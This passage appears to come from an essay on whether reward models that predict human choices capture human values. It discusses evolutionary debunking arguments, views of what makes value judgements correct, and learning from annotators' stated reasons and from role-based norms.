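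Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection has acted on our values in much the same way. It favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and knowing moral truths need not have helped. If so, we have no good reason to trust those values. Some versions of the argument apply to all moral values, while others apply only to particular ones, such as a desire for retribution or a preference for our own species.

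Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", but think that AI developers still have to take them into account. If evolution has given nearly everyone an unjustified desire for retribution, a reward model that accurately predicts people's choices will reward retribution too. Collecting more of the usual human feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because most people have never considered such arguments and may respond to them badly. Dale and Saad suggest using feedback to train AI systems to ask for approval before they take high-stakes actions.

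Some critics reply that the argument would discredit too many other beliefs, since evolution shaped those as well. A defender of the argument can answer that true beliefs about predators kept our ancestors alive, and that we have no similar explanation for moral truths. The philosopher David Enoch's reply is more promising. If survival is generally good, then natural selection would tend to produce creatures who believe this, and they would be right. His reply assumes that survival is good, which a determined sceptic won't grant. But nobody can assess a value without relying on some others, so the sceptic's demand may be unreasonable.

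Debunking arguments are much less of a threat to manners. Dale and Saad observe that these arguments fail against facts about etiquette, because we think that people's attitudes determine those facts and that different attitudes would have produced a different etiquette. Learning where a parish's mourning customs came from wouldn't show that the parishioners were mistaken about them.

However, a value can depend on people's attitudes and still be open to this kind of criticism. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that moral claims are true if they would survive fully informed reflection, and that people would give up this belief if they learned how evolution had produced it. Evidence about its origins would then be evidence that wasting food is sometimes permissible.

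### What prediction is worth on each view of value

How close prediction comes to capturing a value depends on what makes a value judgement correct. The table compares three views that philosophers have held:

| What makes a judgement correct | What accurate prediction achieves | How raters could agree and be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The group's actual responses | Nearly everything, if the data come from the right people and period | They can't, apart from slips |
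| The responses they would have in ideal conditions | A good start | They may all lack a fact or share a bias |
| Something independent of human responses | Evidence, if people tend to be right about such things | The whole population may share an error |

The first view suits concert posters fairly well. A reward model that accurately predicts which posters the people of a city will choose, including new ones, has captured most of what they value in posters.

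It works less well for condolences. Suppose that 90% of annotators choose a message that thanks the hospital for its care, because they don't know that the family blames the hospital for the death. A reward model could predict this majority perfectly. If people's actual responses settled whether a message is considerate, this one would be, but the annotators would surely change their minds if they learned about the family's grievance. They seem to be applying a standard that they could all misapply at once.

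If cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, people's choices are only evidence about whether it is wrong. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a reward model could have predicted every choice and still been wrong about slavery. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Learning from reasons and roles

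Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are clues to human values but don't adequately represent them, and that alignment shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In their view, AI systems should follow norms that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those norms.

Asking annotators for their reasons would reveal more about their values than their choices alone. In the contract software example, one sentence from the user could show whether they care about avoiding harm or about software that adapts, which 40 choices can't show. The *Deep Value Benchmark* results suggest that this would help language models in particular, since they did well when the value was stated and badly when they had to infer it. Meta's Community Alignment dataset already includes many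 such explanations.

People are not always right about why they chose something. A viewer whose price went up because of the wheel would probably explain it by praising the chocolate. Even an inaccurate explanation can be useful, because it shows what the viewer thinks ought to affect the price. If a developer found that the wheel changed people's prices but that nobody ever gave it as a reason, the developer would have good grounds for calling it a bias.

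Norms for a role can also include conditions, like those PRISM's participants wrote into their requests, that people can't express by choosing between two finished messages. People may also want different things from an AI system than from a person. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites research showing that people don't always judge the two in the same way. A parishioner may welcome a neighbour's promise of prayers but find the same promise absurd from a chatbot speaking for itself, and choices between messages from neighbours would not reveal that.

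Negotiated norms still leave open whose standard counts, since someone has to decide who takes part and what happens when they can't agree. They also help little with taste. The band and its audience might agree that a designer's assistant should show several styles and follow the brief, but the assistant would still need a way to identify which posters look good.
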